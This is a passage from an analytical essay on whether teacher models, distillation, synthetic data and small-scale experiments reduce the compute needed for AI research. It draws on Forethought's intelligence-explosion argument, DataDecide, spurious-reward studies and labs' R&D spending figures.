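Most of the improvement from mixing was on tests of common sense and everyday language, where a loss of variety should do the most harm. Mixtures with 60–80% rewritten text gave the best results.

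Kang and colleagues found that training mixtures with about 30% rewritten text usually worked best. At larger data budgets, a mixture with one-third rewritten text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than unfiltered web text. The speedup would probably be smaller compared with well-filtered text. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text.

Textbooks that a model wrote from a topic, rather than by rewriting a page, were much riskier. Students trained only on these textbooks had a notably higher loss, and a mixture with two-thirds textbooks was still worse than web text alone. With one-third textbooks, the student overtook one trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens. Keeping some original data therefore isn't always enough, because the kind and share of synthetic text also matter.

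In Kang and colleagues' experiments, none of the student models wrote training text for another model. The experiments therefore can't show whether small losses would accumulate if a developer trained each new model partly on text from the last one.

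## Whether the gains make exploratory experiments cheaper

A frontier developer can improve a model by training it on its own checked attempts, but finding a method that works first takes experiments. If teacher models and better data reduced the compute needed for those experiments, automated researchers could make faster progress without more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) relies on less compute-intensive experiments to answer one of the main objections to the idea that AI progress could become extremely fast.

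### Forethought's argument

Forethought, a research nonprofit, imagines that AI systems do all the work of AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more of these automated researchers, which then improve the software further. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

Forethought describes the balance with a number, $r$, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. The automated workforce has also doubled by then, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

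$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{\,1/r-1}.$$

If $r=2$, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so progress speeds up. If $r=0.5$, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows.

Forethought estimated from past efficiency gains that $r$ is between 1 and 4. But researchers also had more compute for experiments each year during that period, and without that increase they might have found far fewer improvements.

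Forethought replies that efficiency gains also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a GPT-3-sized model, for example, every researcher with a laptop could run an experiment of that size. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also check an experiment for bugs before running it, or stop it as soon as the result was clear.

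However, Forethought accepts that these workarounds might slow research down. Ideas may also run out sooner when compute is fixed, because past researchers could make the easy discoveries at each new scale. Forethought therefore lowers its estimate of $r$ to between about 0.5 and 2, with the lower values applying if progress needs large experiments. The amount of compute that experiments need could then determine whether progress speeds up or fades.

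### Which experiments get cheaper

The laptop example confuses training a model at GPT-3's scale with matching GPT-3's abilities. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Any ordinary training run of that size takes about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, however good the text is. Efficiency gains have reduced the compute needed to match GPT-3's abilities, which helps with some experiments but not others.

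Many experiments compare two datasets or training methods while keeping the model's size and the number of tokens fixed. Better data raises the scores in these experiments, but the same compute budget still allows the same number of runs. Logit distillation allows fewer, because the teacher model also has to process the text. Changes to the model's design can reduce the compute per run. If a lab switches its test models to a mixture of experts with a fifth of the active parameters, each run takes about a fifth of the compute.

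Other experiments need a model that already has some ability. A researcher testing a reinforcement-learning recipe needs a model that sometimes succeeds at the task, and someone testing a way to run agents needs one that can use tools. Teacher models now make much smaller models capable enough for these experiments, so every trial takes less compute, both to train the model and to run it.

A lab trying to produce an ability no model has can't use a stronger teacher, because none exists. Self-training or an equally strong teacher may still help a little, and so could a better filter for web text, if it works at that scale.

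A worked example shows how much this matters. All its figures are illustrative. Suppose a lab has $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP for experiments and spends a third on each kind:

- For comparisons at a fixed size, it trains models with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens.
- For reinforcement learning, each trial uses as much practice as R1-Zero had, about 5.3 million answers, at an assumed 10,000 tokens each. Generating a token and training on it takes about 8 FLOP per parameter. The lab first needs a 32-billion-parameter model for this, but better teaching then makes one with 4 billion good enough. This is plausible for mathematics, since Qwen3-4B slightly outscored DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on AIME 2024.
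- For a new ability, one attempt takes $10^{25}$ FLOP.

| Experiment | Compute per run (FLOP) | Runs without the teacher's help | Runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison at a fixed size | $4.2\times10^{22}$ | 240 | 240, or 120 if a 21B teacher supplies probabilities |
| Reinforcement-learning recipe | $1.4\times10^{22}$, falling to $1.7\times10^{21}$ | 740 | 5,900 |
| Ability no model yet has | $10^{25}$ | 1 | 1 |

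The figures in the table apply to a lab that already has both starting models or can download them. If the lab had to pre-train the 4-billion-parameter model itself on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, it could run about 5,400 trials instead of 5,900.

The lab can run eight times as many reinforcement-learning trials with the same compute, but its original set of experiments still takes 71% of the original compute, which is only a 1.4-fold saving overall. Greenblatt's formula raises compute to the power of 0.45, so a 1.4-fold saving would speed up progress by about 17%, while an eightfold saving on every experiment would make progress 2.5 times as fast. The lab could do better by shifting compute towards the trials that now need less of it, as long as those trials help it answer the questions it cares about.

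### Choosing data with small runs

Small runs save compute only if they lead to the same decisions as large ones. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this for the choice of pre-training data in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, using 100 tokens per parameter and repeating the runs with different random seeds. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better in small models also had the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests at 1 billion parameters.

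Test runs with 150-million-parameter models identified the better dataset about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of the model's size, so these runs used about 2% of the compute of the largest ones. Most of the mistakes probably involved datasets of similar quality, where a wrong choice does little harm. But a lab that already has good data mostly chooses between datasets of similar quality, so it may be right less than 80% of the time.

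The compute needed also depends on the test. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the largest runs' compute. HellaSwag needed far more. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only the 1-billion-parameter runs did much better than guessing.

Magnusson and colleagues reduced the compute further by changing how they scored the small models. Small models get most hard questions wrong, so counting correct answers reveals little about the datasets. The probability a model assigns to the correct answer can still show which dataset taught it more. Measures like this made five benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests, more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the compute, which is enough to train a model with about 10 million parameters.

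This is a large saving on comparisons at a fixed size, and it needs no teacher. On two mathematics benchmarks, however, the small models' rankings were close to chance on every measure unless the researchers also judged the large models by probability instead of by correct answers.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from small models of several sizes by fitting a curve to their results, but none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at a single size. This weakens Forethought's GPT-4 example, in which OpenAI predicted how one recipe would perform with more compute. A researcher usually needs to know which of two recipes will be better, and the difference between them may be smaller than the error in the prediction.

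It is unclear how well the 80% figure holds for frontier models. The largest runs in the experiment took about $7\times10^{20}$ FLOP, and a $10^{25}$ FLOP run is about 14,000 times as large. A ranking of datasets from small models will be wrong for larger ones if one dataset overtakes another as models grow, and a bigger gap in size makes this more likely. The fitted trends often crossed, although the researchers couldn't easily tell real crossings from noise.

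### When the starting model decides the result

The outcome of an experiment that starts from a capable small model may depend on what that model has already learned. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model for mathematics, with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and by 21.4 points when they rewarded answers at random.

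Random rewards worked nearly three-quarters as well as correct ones on this model, but similar rewards often produced no gain on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. A researcher who tested only the first model might wrongly conclude that the result applies to models in general.

Random rewards should push the model towards and away from each behaviour equally often. Shao and colleagues think the effect comes from a limit that GRPO places on each update. A common setting stops training from raising a token's probability beyond about 1.2 times its old value. A probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. The limit therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so random rewards strengthen what the model already tends to do.

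One of those habits, a useful one, was working through problems by writing computer code. Qwen2.5-Math often did this even though it couldn't run the code. With spurious rewards, the share of its answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that this training makes the model retrieve memorised answers.

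Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that spurious rewards can also help where leaked questions aren't a factor. The paper also notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format, so part of the measured gain may depend on the prompt. A poor prompt lowers the starting score, so a model that only learns the expected format will appear to improve.

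*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested the role of the starting model more directly. When two versions of OLMo 2 were trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, one changed more than the other. For a lab choosing a training recipe, the cause of this difference matters less than the fact that a useless reward can look good when tested on one starting model.

Distilled models may be especially prone to this, although these experiments didn't test it. A student that has copied a teacher's reasoning may already have abilities from the teacher that it doesn't use reliably. A new training recipe could then improve the student by bringing out those abilities, but might do nothing for a frontier model with no such teacher.

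Shao and colleagues recommend testing methods on several families of models. If the lab in the worked example tested each recipe on three small models, its 5,900 trials would cover about 2,000 recipes, still more than the 740 it could test once each on the larger model. A control run with random rewards would also help, but it would require another trial for each model.

### Improvements that small runs miss

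Some methods help large models much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The researchers trained small versions of both, with up to 29 million parameters, and removed improvements one at a time to measure each one's effect. At this scale, all the improvements they tested together made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM. Adding published estimates for better data, mixtures of experts and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76 times.

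The gap between transformers and LSTMs grew with compute. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, the total gain reached 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes accounted for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

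Loss usually falls as a power of compute, which explains why a gain can grow in this way. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is $aC^{-\alpha}$ with the old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ with the new one. The new method then reaches the old one's result with less compute by a factor of

$$f(C)=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta}C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gain rises with compute and may start below 1. Suppose it grows as $C^{0.3}$ and the two methods break even at $10^{19}$ FLOP. In a test at $10^{17}$ FLOP, the new method would need four times as much compute as the old one. At $10^{23}$ FLOP, it would need only about a sixteenth as much. A lab that relied on the small test would reject a method that saves compute at larger scales.

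However, the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, so the 3,360-fold figure depends on the trends continuing across another factor of 100,000 in compute. When the researchers varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%, the two large changes still accounted for most of the total, but that doesn't test whether the trends hold at larger scales.

Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, and they left improvements in data out of the 3,360-fold total. If Millidge is right that most progress comes from better data, their result omits the main source of progress. Anson Ho suggests in Epoch AI's essay that progress from better data may depend less on scale, in which case automated researchers could perhaps make a lot of progress just by building better practice environments. But he adds that these benefits could depend on scale too.

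Ho gives other reasons to think large experiments matter. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, says many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Ho also thinks that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it then.

Distillation makes it cheaper to refine a discovery after someone has made it. DeepSeek's smallest R1 student solves most MATH problems with 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the largest GPT-2 had. Researchers can now study reasoning in a model of that size, but only because DeepSeek first developed it in a much larger one.

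This also affects estimates of $r$. Ho points out that they are typically based on software progress of 3 times a year, so his own estimate of 10 times would raise them. But they also count gains from larger training runs as gains from research, which makes $r$ too high. Borrowed compute causes a similar error. Suppose teacher models supply a factor of 2 of a measured tenfold annual gain. Without them the gain would be fivefold, and $r$ would be 30% lower because it is proportional to the logarithm of the gain. An estimate of 1.4, which implies accelerating progress, would fall to slightly below 1. Ho leans against a software intelligence explosion because he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck.

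### What companies spend on experiments

If companies could avoid most experiments by copying stronger models, they should spend most of their R&D compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu, in Epoch AI's analysis of R&D spending, compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies that published their finances when they went public:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
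|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | \$5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | \$141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | \$216 million | 12.3% |

For every dollar spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent about \$9 on other R&D compute, Z.ai about \$7 and MiniMax about \$3. MiniMax's lower figure is what we would expect from copying, and Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges in its distillation complaint to MiniMax. But the difference may come from MiniMax's Hailuo video models. Without the final runs for those models, final training runs would make up 12.2% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending, almost the same share as Z.ai's. The 12.2% is slightly too low because the total still includes other research on Hailuo.

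The shares cover only three companies and are very uncertain for each, so they don't show how much copying helps. Spending outside final runs also includes synthetic data and unreleased models, so not all of it went to experiments. Still, companies that could learn from the leaders spent several times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs. In another Epoch AI essay, Ho concludes that companies still need experiments when they borrow ideas.

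Companies may run more experiments when each one is cheaper, so experiments can take up a high share of R&D compute even if their unit cost has fallen. The smaller companies spent far less in absolute terms. MiniMax spent about \$109 million on R&D compute outside final runs, compared with OpenAI's \$4.5 billion. Copying may be one reason, but MiniMax also had much less money and weaker models.

Spending is also a poor guide to FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between runs and researchers have to debug failures. DataDecide may be an extreme case. By the usual rule, its 1,050 models took less than $10^{23}$ FLOP in total, which would take about 70,000 chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their top speed. Magnusson and colleagues report using about 820,000. Reducing the FLOP per experiment may therefore save less money than it seems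 to, especially for small runs.

Meanwhile, companies are buying more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about \$50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Much of that compute will serve customers, so the figure doesn't show how much OpenAI needs for research.

### Other ways to save

Better measurement and shared results can reduce the compute needed for experiments that teacher models don't help with. Magnusson and colleagues released all their models, including more than 30,000 versions saved during training. Researchers can try a new test or a new way of predicting results on these models without training their own. Published datasets such as FineWeb-Edu similarly save other developers from repeating the experiments behind them. But these resources are also available to every competitor,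 and they only cover questions that someone has already thought to ask.

Stopping runs early, as Forethought suggests, may save less. In DataDecide, a partly trained large model predicted the better dataset about as well as a smaller model trained with the same compute. A lab can save compute by stopping a large run once the answer is clear, but it could have learned about as much from a small run. Automated researchers might gain more by choosing better experiments, or by doing work on prompts and tools that needs little training compute. Nobody has measured how much either approach would save at a frontier lab.

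Frontier labs can also use their own older models as teachers, and competitors can't cut off access to those. Last year's best model is far stronger than the small models used in experiments, though too weak to teach next year's model everything it needs. A lab could distil it into a 4-billion-parameter model and use that to test thousands of ways of training agents, as in the worked example. Because the older model already exists and has paying users, the lab would need to run only a few of these tests to justify the extra compute.

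These trials start from abilities that last year's model, the teacher, already had. A recipe that makes its small student more reliable may not help a model meant to surpass the teacher. The lab can find out only by trying the recipe at the frontier, where the budget in the worked example is enough for one attempt.
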